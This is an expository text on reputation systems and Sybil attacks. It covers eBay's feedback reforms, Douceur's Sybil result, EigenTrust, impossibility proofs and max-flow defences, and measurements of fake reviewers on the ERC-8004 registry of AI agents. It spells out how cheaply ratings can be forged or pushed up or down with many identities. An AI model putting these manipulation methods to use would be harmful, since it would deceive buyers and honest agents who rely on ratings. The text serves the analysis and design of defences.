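Bolton and colleagues advised eBay on how to remove the threat of retaliation, and compared two designs. Under the first, neither side would see the other's rating until both had rated or the deadline had passed. RentACoder, a site where programmers bid for work, adopted such a rule in 2005, and the correlation between the two sides' ratings fell from 0.62 to 0.21. Under the second, buyers could give sellers an additional set of ratings, to which sellers could not respond.

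Both designs risk reducing the number of ratings, because traders return good ratings as well as bad ones. Many eBay sellers promised a good rating to buyers who gave them one, which led buyers to rate satisfactory sales. About 70 per cent of eBay traders left ratings. On Amazon's German site, where in practice only buyers rated, a small survey of sellers suggested that about 41 per cent of sales received a rating.

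eBay chose the second design in 2007 and went further in May 2008, when it stopped sellers from leaving negative or neutral ratings for buyers at all. It also abolished mutual withdrawal, based the percentage of positive ratings on the past twelve months (so that old complaints would eventually stop counting), and removed bad ratings left by members it had suspended. eBay's *Upcoming Changes to Feedback* (2008) gives fear of retaliation as a main reason, and adds that buyers who received negative ratings had been buying less.

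The reform shifted some of the power to threaten from sellers to buyers. A buyer could now, for example, demand free overnight delivery and threaten a negative rating if the seller refused. eBay abolished the withdrawal of ratings partly because a buyer could otherwise leave the negative rating first and then offer to remove it for a price. The company soon let sellers request revisions again, but only for up to five of every thousand ratings they received. Bolton, Breuer and colleagues argue in *Fixing Feedback Revision Rules in Online Markets* (2021) that common withdrawal rules on other sites still invite this kind of bargaining.

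### From postcard dealers to software agents

Some of eBay's problems came from human habits. Buyers could miss complaints that were one click away, and they did not always leave ratings. An agent can read a seller's whole history before every purchase and, if its principal tells it to, leave a rating after every job.

In the laboratory market, mutual withdrawal of complaints did less damage than the total collapse of cooperation predicted by a theory of purely self-interested players. This was partly because some human buyers refused to withdraw a deserved complaint, even though they then had to keep an undeserved one on their own record. An agent instructed only to protect its own score would always agree to withdraw. Markets for agents therefore have more reason than eBay had to hide each side's rating until both have submitted one, and to prevent bargaining over ratings afterwards.

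The biggest difference is how much effort it takes to start again. Resnick and colleagues suggest that eBay's ratings may have worked partly because becoming a seller took time and skill, which discouraged dishonest people from joining. A postcard dealer who abandoned an account still had to photograph and describe the same stock, have a bank account to receive payment, and post parcels from somewhere. Swanson used eight names at once, but he had to maintain a separate email address and page design for each.

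A translation agent has no stock or parcels to slow it down. If the only penalty for a new name is an 8 per cent discount on each $10 job, the agent loses 80 cents a job. The $8 it gains from one careless translation covers the discount on ten jobs, so cheating is profitable whenever the agent can stop giving the discount in fewer than ten.

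## File-sharing networks: forging a reputation with many identities

eBay could suspend a member, and it could refuse a rating from anyone who had not completed a sale. The file-sharing networks of the early 2000s had no company in that position. Napster, launched in 1999, relied on a central index and collapsed under litigation, as *Choosing Reputable Servents in a P2P Network* (2002) recounts. Gnutella, one of the networks that followed, had no centre. Each peer (a computer running the software) passed requests on to its neighbours, and any peer that claimed to have the file could answer. According to *A Survey of Recent Advancements in Secure Peer-to-Peer Networks* (2025), peer-to-peer networks are vulnerable because nobody controls who joins and there is no authority that everyone trusts.

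*The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks* (Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina, 2003) cites measurements of Gnutella in which fewer than 7 per cent of peers supplied over half the files and as many as 25 per cent shared none. Malicious peers did more harm than those who shared nothing, because they answered almost any request with decoys, which were files that had been tampered with or did not work. Blacklisting the decoys was futile because their makers could produce any number of new ones. The paper therefore proposes rating the peers instead, but an attacker can also produce any number of new peers.

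### Testing whether two peers are distinct

In *The Sybil Attack*, Douceur (2002) asked whether a peer can tell that two identifiers belong to different parties. Many networks stored copies of a file on several machines so that no single one could destroy it, or split private data so that no single one could read it. These protections depended on different parties controlling the machines. Similarly, the publisher from the earlier example might have three agents check a translation independently. If one operator runs all three, the second and third checks add no independent confirmation.

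In Douceur's model, peers know each other only through messages. Each honest party presents one identifier, while a dishonest party may present several. Cryptographic keys prevent anyone from impersonating an existing identifier, but they don't show that two keys have different owners. Without a trusted authority, a peer can either test identifiers itself or rely on other peers' tests.

The only direct test is to set tasks that one party could not do alone. Douceur describes three kinds:

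- **Communication.** The tester broadcasts a request and accepts only replies that arrive within a short time.
- **Storage.** Each identifier has to store a large amount of unique data that cannot be compressed. The tester keeps small excerpts and asks for them later.
- **Computation.** The tester sends each identifier a random number y. The identifier has to find x and z such that a hash function (which scrambles any input into a fixed-length number) turns x, y and z together into a number ending in n zeros in binary. This takes a number of attempts proportional to 2ⁿ, but checking the answer takes only one.

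These tests measure resources, which peers hold in unequal amounts. An attacker with ρ times the resources of the weakest honest peer can pass under ρ names, rounded down. If the weakest honest peer is an old laptop and the attacker rents servers with a thousand times its computing power, a puzzle that the laptop can solve in time will admit a thousand Sybils. A harder puzzle admits fewer, but it also excludes the laptop.

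The tests also have to be simultaneous. If a puzzle takes a minute to solve and newcomers can solve it whenever they like, even the laptop can collect 1,440 identifiers a day. Storage tests are a partial exception, because the tester can keep asking for new excerpts of the data and drop any identifier that fails. However, a storage test works only if the data fill most of a peer's disk, which leaves little space for anything useful.

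A peer in a large network can't practically test every identifier itself, so it might accept any newcomer that, say, three accepted identifiers vouch for. Three dishonest parties can then admit as many Sybils as they like. One attacker with three times the minimum resources can do the same by passing the direct test under three names and having those identifiers vouch for the rest.

Even an attacker with minimal resources can exploit vouching if honest peers run their tests at different times. Suppose there are 3,000 honest peers and each name needs three vouchers. The attacker passes three peers' tests under one name, then uses the same computer to pass another three peers' tests under a second. Repeating this gives it 1,000 names, each with three honest vouchers. In general, the number of names it can get is the number of honest peers divided by the number of vouchers required, rounded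 down.

Douceur concludes that the tests work only if all parties have nearly equal resources, all of them test every identifier at the same time, and the number of vouchers exceeds the number of dishonest parties in the whole system. He considers none of these conditions realistic in a large network. The number of dishonest parties tends to grow with the network, so the required number of vouchers grows too.

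### What Douceur's result leaves open

A trusted authority can still solve the problem, and many systems implicitly rely on one. Some networks of the time derived a peer's identifier from its internet address, so they depended on the organisations that allocate addresses. Douceur warned that a proposed privacy feature, which let computers change their own addresses, would undermine this protection even though it was unrelated to file sharing. Systems that identify peers by keys built into hardware similarly depend on the manufacturer.

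*A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* points out that Douceur offers no method for an authority to tell people apart. In practice, somebody has to check applicants by hand or in person, which is slow and expensive. The authority must also find and revoke lost or stolen identities.

A network can also tolerate some Sybils if they are costly enough. If the network works as long as fewer than a third of identifiers are dishonest, and each dishonest party can afford ten identifiers, it can tolerate one dishonest party in thirty. That may be acceptable for exchanging songs, but the approach is less reassuring where a well-funded fraud operation can afford ten thousand identifiers.

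Douceur's argument also concerns only whether a peer can recognise Sybils. A reputation rule might instead allow an attacker to create any number of them without gaining an advantage. EigenTrust came close to this for groups of colluding peers, though free identifiers remained a problem.

### EigenTrust

EigenTrust, the algorithm that Kamvar and colleagues proposed, is based on the idea that a peer with a good record of supplying files probably also rates others honestly. Each peer's score is therefore the sum of the trust other peers place in it, weighted by their own scores. Because the scores depend on one another, a computer finds them by repeated calculation.

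1. Each peer i counts its satisfactory downloads from each peer j and subtracts the unsatisfactory ones. Negative totals become zero.
2. Peer i divides these totals by their sum. The result, c_ij, is the share of i's trust that goes to j. All these shares together form the matrix C. Because each peer's shares add up to 1, a peer cannot gain influence by giving its friends enormous ratings.
3. The designers choose a few pre-trusted peers, such as the network's first members, and divide a starting weight of 1 among them. The list of starting weights is p. A peer that trusts nobody counts as trusting the pre-trusted peers.
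4. Starting from t = p, the algorithm repeatedly replaces the list of scores t with

   (1 − a)C′t + ap,

   where C′ is the transpose of C (its rows and columns exchanged) and a is a constant between 0 and 1. When the scores stop changing, they are final.

In a simulated network of 1,000 peers, this took fewer than ten repetitions.

The formula also describes a random walk. A visitor moves from peer to peer, choosing each next peer in proportion to how much the current one trusts it. With probability a, the visitor instead jumps to a pre-trusted peer. A peer's score is the share of time the visitor spends there. The same idea underlies PageRank, Google's method for ranking web pages by the links between them.

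Step 2 gives a peer that has cheated i repeatedly the same zero as a peer i has never met. A cheater therefore gains little by taking a new name, but the scores also don't separate honest newcomers from known cheaters.

### Why the jumps matter

Suppose A and B are honest, and M1 and M2 belong to one attacker. B gives all its trust to A. A gives 90 per cent of its trust to B and 10 per cent to M1, which once sent A a good file. M1 and M2 trust only each other.

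If a is 0, the visitor never jumps. Each time it leaves A, it has a one-in-ten chance of going to M1, and from there it can never return. If half the weight starts on A and half on B, the honest pair's share falls to 35 per cent after 20 steps and to about half of one per cent after 100. A's single rating of M1 eventually gives the attacker the entire score.

Now let a be 0.2, with p split equally between A and B. The final scores satisfy

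A = 0.8B + 0.1 and B = 0.72A + 0.1,

which gives A about 42 per cent and B about 41 per cent. M1 gets 9 per cent and M2 gets 8 per cent, so the colluders hold about 17 per cent together. They still keep the visitor longer than they should, but it escapes after five steps on average. Raising a to 0.5 would cut their share to about 5 per cent. The scores would then depend more on who the designers chose to trust and less on the peers' experience.

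The attacker still gains by inventing M2. Without it, M1 would trust nobody, so its trust would return to A and B, and M1 would score only about 4 per cent. One Sybil therefore more than doubles M1's score and roughly quadruples the attacker's total. More Sybils that trust only each other would not increase that total, because it depends on how often the visitor arrives from A and how soon the visitor jumps away.

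The defence fails if the attacker controls a pre-trusted peer, since the visitor then keeps jumping to it. Kamvar and colleagues advise choosing very few pre-trusted peers, such as the network's designers. EigenTrust can therefore run without a central company, but someone whom everyone trusts must still choose p.

### How EigenTrust performed in simulations

Kamvar and colleagues simulated a file-sharing network with 63 good peers, three of them pre-trusted, and a varying number of malicious ones. The malicious peers connected to the best-connected members and answered a large share of requests, so they did disproportionate damage. When they made up 40 per cent of the network, about 87 per cent of downloads were fake if peers chose their sources at random, compared with around 10 per cent if they used EigenTrust. The rate could hardly have fallen to zero, because good peers passed on bad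 files by mistake in 5 per cent of cases.

Because of the pre-trusted peers, it made almost no difference whether the malicious peers acted alone or all rated each other highly. Without pre-trusted peers, collusion raised the malicious peers' scores considerably.

In one set of simulations, the attackers did better when they earned trust by sending some genuine files. They did the most damage when half their files were genuine, which made 28 per cent of all downloads fake. They did even better when some malicious peers supplied only genuine files and used the trust they earned to recommend others that supplied only fakes. With about 500 genuine uploads, this arrangement produced around 5,000 fake downloads, compared with about 2,500 when every malicious peer did some of both. The recommending peers never sent a bad file, so the peers that downloaded from them had no reason to rate them lower.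 An operator could do the same with one excellent translation agent that recommends a series of fraudulent ones.

EigenTrust also fails to stop an on-off attack in which a peer sends a virus with every hundredth file and behaves perfectly otherwise. Kamvar and colleagues thought this mattered less when people mostly exchanged music.

All these simulations fixed the number of malicious peers in advance. Kamvar and colleagues discuss a Sybil attack with unlimited new identifiers but report no simulation of it. The weak point is how the network treats newcomers. If peers always downloaded from the source with the highest score, one peer would serve almost everyone and newcomers would never get a chance. Peers therefore chose sources with probability proportional to their scores, with a fixed 10 per cent chance of picking a peer whose score was zero.

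An attacker can fill this newcomer group with thousands of identifiers, using each to send one fake file and then discarding the identifier. About one in ten choices will then go to the attacker, however good the scores are. If the group contains 10,000 Sybils and ten honest newcomers, each honest newcomer gets only about one in 100,000 of the network's choices and can hardly build a reputation. Feldman and colleagues' adaptive policy had the same problem when one operator supplied most of the strangers.

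Sybils could also corrupt the calculation of scores. To stop peers from inventing their own scores, EigenTrust has several other peers calculate each one and takes a majority vote. Kamvar and colleagues estimate that a collective with more than 40 per cent of the network could influence the result, and their simulations assume that no collective does so. They thought a group that large was unlikely unless one attacker had created it.

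The proposed remedy was to make new identifiers require effort to obtain, for example by asking applicants to read text from an image, which computers of the time could not do. A network for AI agents cannot use such a test on the agents themselves, because honest applicants are software too.

### Copying the whole network

Cheng and Friedman (2005), in *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms*, proved that without pre-trusted peers, no rule in a large class can make Sybils useless. These are the symmetric rules, in which a peer's score depends only on its position in the network of ratings, not on its name. Symmetry seems fair, and EigenTrust would be symmetric if p gave every peer the same weight.

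A reputation rule is Sybil-proof if nobody can raise their standing by adding identifiers. *Network Economics* (Loiseau, 2016) distinguishes being Sybil-proof in value, where an attacker can't raise their score this way, from being Sybil-proof in rank, where an attacker can't catch up with someone who was ahead. A theorem shows that no symmetric rule is Sybil-proof in rank, except a trivial one that never puts anyone ahead of anyone else.

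The proof starts with any network in which some peer W has a higher score than the attacker. The attacker creates a Sybil for every peer in the network, including W and itself, and has the Sybils rate each other as the originals do. There are now two identical networks, and a symmetric rule treats both the same way, so it must give the copy of W the same score as W. The attacker controls that copy, so one of its identities now ties with a peer that used to outscore it.

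If scores must add up to 1, this attack may halve everyone's score, but the attacker still catches up in rank. The attacker needs only the public ratings and enough identifiers. At the median price of $0.0027 per rating mentioned earlier, copying a network with 10,000 ratings would cost $27.

The theorem applies to a single snapshot of the network. A rule that also used the dates of the ratings could distinguish the original network from a copy added overnight. But an attacker could build the copy gradually from the beginning, and a rule that distrusts recent identifiers treats honest newcomers worse until they have earned trust.

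To escape the theorem, a rule has to give some identifiers a special role. EigenTrust does this with its pre-trusted peers. The copies score zero because nobody in the original network has rated them and the jumps never lead to them. But M2 increased the attacker's score even with pre-trusted peers, so breaking the symmetry is not enough by itself.

A rule can also calculate reputation from the asker's viewpoint, for example by measuring the maximum flow of trust from the asker to the agent it is considering. Traupman, in *Resisting Sybils in Peer-to-peer Markets*, calls full personalisation of this kind a necessary condition for a Sybil-proof system. The asker knows which of its own past dealings were real, so it doesn't need anyone else to choose p. However, each agent no longer has a single public score. A publisher's agent that has never dealt with anyone also has no trusted contacts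 to start from, and that is when it most needs a reputation system.

### When peers work for each other

An attacker can still profit from having many identifiers even when a viewpoint-based rule stops it from raising the score of any one of them. *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems* (Stannat, Ileri and colleagues, 2021) studied this problem in networks where peers do measurable work for each other, such as sending files, and help those with good scores.

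The simplest rule scores each peer by the work it has done minus the work it has received. An attacker can create 100 Sybils that each report receiving ten hours of work from the attacker, who then gets credit for 1,000 hours. The Sybils carry the matching debts, and the attacker abandons those identities. Requiring both parties to sign each report doesn't help, because the attacker holds both keys.

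Suppose A instead counts work only if a chain of dealings connects it to A. The attacker M does five hours of real work for A, then reports that 100 Sybils have each done five hours of work for M. If the rule only caps each Sybil's score at M's, each can still score five. A may then do five hours of work for each Sybil, 500 hours in all, in return for five. Stannat and colleagues call this a parallel attack and note that rules based on maximum flow are vulnerable to it. In a serial attack, the Sybils form a chain, each claiming to have worked for the one before.

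Stannat and colleagues call an attack strongly beneficial if the attacker gains without doing any work for honest peers, or if the ratio of gain to work grows without limit as the attacker adds Sybils. Using this definition, they corrected an impossibility proof by Seuken and Parkes, which had treated an attack as requiring no work although the attacker first had to do some for an honest peer. Seuken and Parkes accepted the correction. The impossibility result still holds for rules that let each new Sybil gain a score without reducing the scores of the others.

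Stannat and colleagues then proved that strongly beneficial attacks, measured in scores, are impossible if a rule meets these conditions:

- A peer has a positive score only if a chain of work connects it to the party asking.
- All the Sybils attached directly to one peer together score no more than a single Sybil would there.
- The scores along a chain of Sybils do not rise, and their sum stays finite however long the chain is.
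- Several routes to a peer count for no more than the sum of what each would count for alone.
- Trust passed along a route never exceeds the trust at its weakest link.

A variation on the random walk illustrates the conditions on parallel and serial attacks. The visitor in the earlier example now starts at A or B and has a 20 per cent chance of stopping before each step. A peer's score is the chance that the visitor ever reaches it, instead of the time the visitor spends there. M1 scores 17 per cent whether or not M2 exists, because nothing M1 does after the visitor first arrives can change the chance of that arrival. If M1 divides its trust among a thousand Sybils that trust nobody, their scores total less than 14 per cent. If it arranges them in a chain, they score 14, 11, 9 per cent and so on, for a total of at most 68 per cent. M1 and its Sybils together can never score more than 85 per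 cent, five times M1's own score.

Such rules are called hitting-time mechanisms. In *Personalized Hitting Time for Informative Trust Mechanisms Despite Sybils*, Liu, Parkes and Seuken found that attackers could still benefit significantly from Sybils under a global version, and proposed a version based on a particular peer's viewpoint.

A limit of five times is much weaker than being Sybil-proof. An attacker that wants to take unlimited work must also contribute unlimited work, but it may do only one hour for every five it takes. Even this holds only if limited scores lead to limited work, which Stannat and colleagues must assume separately. Their counterexample is a version of PageRank in which no score can exceed 1. An attacker can add a single Sybil and have the two report huge amounts of work for each other. Its real debts to honest peers are negligible compared with these invented debts,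 so its score barely falls however much work it takes.

The conditions also limit the scores of honest peers. Suppose ten honest translation agents have so far worked only for M. A cannot distinguish them from ten Sybils that M has invented, so a rule that limits the Sybils' combined score must also limit theirs. Each can get a better score only by working for someone else whom A has reason to trust.

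## ERC-8004: a public register of AI agents and their ratings

Most of the evidence on forged reputations in file-sharing networks comes from simulations and proofs. Since 29 January 2026, researchers have also been able to observe a live reputation system that any AI agent can join. It is built on ERC-8004, a standard for a public register of agents and their ratings. The register runs on Ethereum, a blockchain (a shared record that many computers keep in identical copies and from which nobody can delete an entry). A few days later, the register also launched on BNB Smart Chain and Base, two compatible and cheaper blockchains.

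De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis (2025) published the first draft of *ERC-8004* in August 2025. Its authors came from MetaMask, the Ethereum Foundation, Google and Coinbase, according to Singh (2026). The proposal is meant to let agents from different organisations find and hire each other without an earlier relationship, with stronger checks for a medical diagnosis than for a pizza order.

### The three registries

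Each registry is a program stored on the blockchain. The identity registry gives every agent a number and a token. Whoever holds the token controls the entry and can transfer it, along with its ratings, to someone else. The token points to a file with the agent's name, a description, and the web addresses where other software can reach it. The owner can change this file at any time and keep the same number. A later draft on Ethereum's standards site states that the registry can prove which file belongs to an agent but cannot guarantee that the agent does what the file claims.

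The reputation registry stores ratings. A rating is a number with up to two labels, such as "quality" or "uptime", and optionally a link to a file with more detail. Any blockchain address can rate any agent, except the addresses listed as the agent's owner or operators. Anyone can create as many addresses as they like for free.

In the early drafts, an agent that accepted a client's job was supposed to authorise that client to rate it. This would have stopped strangers from posting complaints about an agent they had never hired, but an owner could still have authorised its own Sybils. A dishonest agent could also have taken a job without authorising the client. The deployed version doesn't require authorisation, so strangers can post praise or complaints.

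The validation registry is for independent checks of an agent's work. The agent's owner names a validator and gives it the data it needs, and the validator records a verdict. The validator might rerun the job with money at stake, or check a cryptographic proof that a particular model produced the output. Both methods suit calculations better than translations, since two good translations of a manual will differ, and a proof that the right model ran doesn't show that the translation is good. Because the owner chooses the validator, a verdict is only as reliable as the validator's own reputation. Researchers who looked for a working validation registry on the three blockchains in 2026 did not find one, so none of this has been tested there in practice.

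### Revoking a rating and replying to it

A client can revoke a rating it gave. The registry then marks the rating as revoked and leaves it out of the average, but everyone can still see it. The agent can't remove a rating, but it can reply to one, for instance to show that it paid a refund. Anyone else can reply too, so a monitoring service could use a reply to mark a rating as spam. Replies don't affect the average.

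Suppose the Finnish translation agent misreads a deadline and a publisher rates it 10 out of 100. The agent refunds the fee and the publisher revokes the rating. The agent's average rating recovers at once, but later customers can still look up the late job and the refund. An agent has less scope than eBay's sellers had to retaliate against a bad rating and then bargain over its removal, because the agent's clients need not be in the register. However, the standard does not stop a client from posting an undeserved 10 and demanding payment to revoke it.

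So far, clients seem to have revoked very few ratings. *A dataset of early blockchain-registered AI agents on Ethereum* (Liu, 2026) reports that the first 10,000 agents had 980 ratings about ten weeks after the launch, and that clients had revoked none of them.

A public record also has a drawback for honest reviewers. *Anonymous Credentials for Trustless Agents (ACTA)* points out that every rating permanently shows who rated whom, so a competitor can work out which agents a firm uses. A firm that wants to keep this private can either give no ratings or use a new address for each one, but using new addresses makes it look exactly like a Sybil.

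### What the authors left to others

The reputation registry can calculate an agent's average rating, but ERC-8004 doesn't offer the raw average as a trust score. The draft on Ethereum's site warns that an average over all reviewers is open to Sybil attacks. In the deployed version, the caller must supply a list of reviewers before the program calculates anything. Other people are expected to build reputation systems for the reviewers and to calculate more complicated scores off the blockchain. The standard also leaves out payments and any penalty for a dishonest validator.

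A list of trusted reviewers would serve the same purpose as EigenTrust's pre-trusted peers, but a new buyer has to get one from somebody else. Some services have begun to help by filtering ratings. Quicknode's (2026) website for browsing the register counts a rating only if it is between 0 and 100, has an approved label and has not been revoked. *Trustless Agents Plus (TAP)* proposes combining an agent's scores from several blockchains. It would halve the score of an agent with a single rating and give full weight only to scores based on at least 1,024 ratings.

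### Who has registered

*Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, by Xihan Xiong and five colleagues, covers every registration and rating on the three blockchains up to 13 May 2026. Its main counts are as follows.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registrations | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Share with a valid file that lists a service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
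| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Rated agents | 1,559 | 4,310 | 28,592 |
| Ratings with no evidence of a payment or task | 98.7% | 100% | 99.3% |
| Median cost of posting a rating | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |
| Reviewers flagged as likely Sybils | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents left with no rating without the flagged reviewers | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

Most of the 173,473 registrations don't lead to an agent that anyone could hire. On Ethereum, 53 per cent of the entries don't point to a file. On BNB Smart Chain, 83 per cent have a valid file, but around half of all entries there use a single template for a trading agent, and very few list a service. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) reports that *From Agent Identity to Agent Economy* (Mafrur and Khusumanegara, 2026) also found many registrations but little activity during early adoption.

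An owner may register an empty entry to reserve an identity before the agent is ready, so an empty entry is not necessarily a sign of fraud. Similarly, an account that receives thousands of entries may be distributing them rather than operating thousands of fake agents. For example, an account linked to the platform Nookplot received 6,975 identities on Base and transferred 6,909 of them to different addresses.

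Registrations have grown much more than usable entries since then. *Where agents are being paid*, a page from the commercial data service ASPERN, which covers more blockchains than the study, lists 588,846 entries on 8 October 2026, of which 199,780 had a readable description. By 1 December, ASPERN counted 2,358,039 entries, of which 210,019 had a description stored on the blockchain itself. The two measures of a description may not match exactly, but about 1.8 million new entries seem to have brought only some 10,000 new descriptions.

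Almost every new entry also has its own owner address. The number of distinct owners rose by 1.7 million over the same eight weeks. A platform may have signed up its users, or somebody may have run a script that created a new address for each entry, and the two would look the same in the register.

Listed services don't always work, either. On 30 November, ASPERN contacted 2,088 servers behind listed agents and got a successful reply from 279.

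### What the ratings measure

The standard deliberately lets reviewers use any number and any label, because a developer may want to record a response time or a month's revenue as well as a mark out of 100. A plain average mixes all of these. On Base, Xiong and colleagues found 764 values above 100, of which 730 were amounts of revenue. An agent with a quality rating of 100 and a revenue of $1,600 would have an average "rating" of 850.

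Selecting one label does not solve this. Reviewers on Ethereum who used the label "review" gave a median rating of 4, but a quarter of their ratings were 86 or higher, so some were presumably rating out of 5 and others out of 100. The scores don't agree across blockchains either. For 159 agents with ratings on both BNB Smart Chain and Base, the two averages were practically uncorrelated.

Reviewers can attach proof of payment or a task number to show that they dealt with the agent, but between 98.7 and 100 per cent of ratings have neither. An honest client may have left these fields empty, so the researchers checked whether reviewers on Base had ever paid anyone through x402, a system that lets software pay for web services automatically. Only 6.2 per cent had sent any payment of the type x402 uses. Some of the rest may have used a free service or paid in another way, but most of them probably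 were not paying customers.

### The price of moving a score

Suppose an agent has n ratings with an average of m, and an attacker wants to move the average to τ with one more rating, v. The new average is (nm + v)/(n + 1). Setting this equal to τ gives

v = (n + 1)τ − nm.

The most-rated agent in the data had 1,552 ratings with an average of 99.9. The attacker can bring that average down to zero with a single rating of v = 0 − 1,552 × 99.9, or about −155,000. The registry accepts any number from −10³⁸ to 10³⁸. More honest ratings don't prevent the attack, because the attacker can submit a more negative number.

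An obvious defence is to ignore values outside the range from 0 to 100, as Quicknode's explorer does. The attacker then has to post several ratings. With k ratings of 100, the average becomes (nm + 100k)/(n + k), and it reaches τ when

k = n(τ − m)/(100 − τ),

rounded up. An agent with 300 ratings and an average of 80 needs 300 top ratings to reach 90, and 900 to reach 95. At the median price on Base, these cost 81 cents and $2.43. On Ethereum they cost $16.50 and $49.50.

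Few agents have close to 300 ratings. The average is between two and seven, depending on the blockchain. Xiong and colleagues calculate that the median agent needs only one top rating to reach 90, and that between 68 and 88 per cent of agents need five or fewer.

Pushing a good agent below a high threshold is even cheaper, because one zero offsets nine perfect ratings when the threshold is 90. A competitor could bring the agent with 1,552 ratings below 90 by submitting 171 zeros, which would cost 46 cents on Base.

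Using the median instead of the average protects against a single absurd rating but not against many false ones. An attacker who posts 301 ratings controls the median of an agent that had 300, again for 81 cents. Rewarding agents for having many ratings has the same weakness, since the 1,024 ratings that earn full weight under *Trustless Agents Plus* would cost about $2.76.

Whether these attacks are worth even a few cents depends on how much a good score can earn. The researchers looked at agents on Base that had received payments into a wallet of their own. The median agent had received 70 cents in total, 259 times the price of one rating, and the mean was $16.74. The comparison is rough. The totals leave out payments into shared wallets and payments through an escrow account, so the true amounts are higher. But an attacker would gain only the extra business that a better score brings in,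 not everything an agent has ever earned. The study did not measure whether customers look at the scores at all, but it does show that the price of a rating would not stop anybody once scores began to matter.

### Reviewers with a common funder

The ban on rating one's own agent applies only to addresses that the register links to that agent. An owner can avoid it by using a new address, but that address needs some of the blockchain's currency to pay the transaction fee. The first payment into it is public and usually has to come from somewhere the owner already has money.

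Xiong and colleagues looked for Sybils by tracing where each reviewer's money came from. They found the address that first funded the reviewer, then the address that first funded that one, and so on back to a root. They grouped reviewers that had the same root, as well as reviewers on two blockchains that had been funded by the same address. They excluded programs that send money automatically, because many unrelated people use them.

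By this test, between 59.2 and 90.6 per cent of reviewers belonged to a group. On BNB Smart Chain, the groups contained only about 45 reviewers, who wrote 96 per cent of the ratings there. Removing all the groups' ratings left 15.8 per cent of rated agents with no ratings on Ethereum, 77.9 per cent on BNB Smart Chain and 86.8 per cent on Base.

A common funder suggests coordination but doesn't prove it. A platform may put a little money into each new user's wallet to get them started, and an exchange may send withdrawals to thousands of customers from one address. Those users could be independent people with honest opinions. The test also misses an attacker who funds each address from a different source. The real share of Sybils could therefore be higher or lower than these percentages.

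The behaviour of some groups is less ambiguous. One operator on Base funded 80 wallets. Each wallet gave ten agents a score of 100, and 79 of the wallets had no further activity. On Ethereum, nine reviewers with the same funder wrote 90 ratings for three agents, nearly all of them 100.

The largest group on BNB Smart Chain is harder to explain as an attempt to buy praise. Its 20 reviewers wrote 21,863 ratings, about three quarters of the blockchain's total, and most of the scores were 70. Among agents that still had other ratings, removing the flagged ones raised the typical score on BNB Smart Chain by 9 points. On Ethereum it lowered the typical score by 11 points, as one would expect if the groups were promoting agents. A company that tests agents automatically from several wallets might leave the same traces as the BNB Smart Chain group, but even then the ratings wouldn't be evidence of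 thousands of satisfied customers.

Counts that don't depend on who funded whom also show how few reviewers there are. In Liu's data, one address wrote 66 per cent of the ratings. By 1 December 2026, ten addresses had written 34 per cent of the 911,582 ratings that ASPERN counted, and 92 per cent of rated agents had only one reviewer.

### Six proposed changes

Xiong and colleagues recommend six changes to the standard:

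1. Define one test for whether an agent is live, and hide entries that fail it from searches.
2. Give each label a fixed unit and range, and reserve one label for an overall rating.
3. Replace the plain average with a median or trimmed mean, limit how much any one reviewer can contribute, and give more weight to agents with many distinct reviewers who can show evidence.
4. Require each rating to refer to a payment or task that others can verify, or at least show how many ratings do.
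5. Make influence more expensive as the stakes rise, for example through a deposit that a reviewer loses if a dispute goes against them.
6. Provide a standard Sybil filter that groups reviewers by funder or by verified identity and caps the influence of each group.

They sent their main findings to the Ethereum team behind the proposal and revised the paper in response. They did not build or test any of the changes. Ethereum's standards repository added two more drafts for agents in October 2026. EconoTimes' *Ethereum Repository Adds Two Draft Proposals for AI Agent Standards* (2026) describes one as covering group decisions and the other as linking directory entries to records on the blockchain, so neither revises the rating system.

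The live test and the fixed scales look like clear improvements, since they require little effort from honest users and every buyer would otherwise have to invent its own. They would make the ratings readable, but the ratings could still be false.

The changes aimed at Sybils involve harder trade-offs. A cap on ratings from clients with the same funder would treat 5,000 genuine customers of one platform as a single client, and a careful attacker would avoid it by using several funders. Requiring a deposit would make fake ratings expensive, but even a small deposit might put off most honest reviewers, because a client gains nothing from rating a job it has already paid for.

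Evidence of a payment seems the most promising requirement, but only if the registry checks it. Reviewers can currently write anything in the payment field, and on Base 92.6 per cent of ratings were flagged, both among those that claimed a payment and among those that gave no evidence. Even a genuine payment to the right agent proves little if the reviewer and the agent have the same owner, who gets the money back and spends only the transaction fee.

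## Anduin and AgentValve: judging agents by payments and paths of trust

An owner loses only the transaction fee when it pays itself, but the full amount when it pays anyone else. Two proposals from late 2026 use this difference to judge agents. Anduin, from the research group of the payments company Circle, ranks service providers by who has paid them. AgentValve, by researchers at Purdue University, Google and Mysten Labs, limits how much buyers can lose to dishonest providers. Both use an older method for measuring how much trust can pass through a network.

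### Maximum flow

In a network of water pipes, the maximum flow from one point to another is the most water that can pass between them without exceeding any pipe's capacity. In a trust network, the junctions are agents, and a link's capacity is the amount that one agent will risk on another.

*AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) gives an example in which an attacker controls several Sybils, and only two links, each with a capacity of 10, connect the honest agents to them. The attacker can give the links between its own identities any capacity, such as 1,000. But every path from an honest agent to a Sybil has to cross one of the two links, so at most 20 can pass in total, however many Sybils there are.

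A cut is a set of links whose removal separates two parts of a network, and the flow between those parts cannot exceed the cut's total capacity. An attacker gains nothing by copying the whole network, the attack that defeats symmetric rules, because no honest agent has a link to the copies. The attacker can raise the limit only by getting honest agents to extend more trust.

The limit of 20 applies to the total that passes at the same time. A system has to track used capacity, or the parallel attack described earlier will give every Sybil a score of 20.

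### Links from friendships and sales

*SybilGuard* (Yu, Kaminsky and colleagues, 2006) bases its defence on friendships. Two users have a link if they know each other and trust each other not to launch a Sybil attack. An attacker can invent many identities but can't easily get many people to trust them.

Each user's software traces a route of w steps through the network. Users forward routes by a fixed rule, so two routes that arrive over the same link also leave over the same link. A user accepts a stranger if their routes cross. The routes of two honest users very probably cross. To reach an honest user's route, a Sybil's route must pass through a link between the attacker and an honest user, and routes that pass through the same link merge. An honest user therefore accepts at most about w Sybils for each such link. In a network of a million users, w was roughly 2,000, so an attacker who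 had fooled ten people into linking with them could bring in up to 20,000 Sybils.

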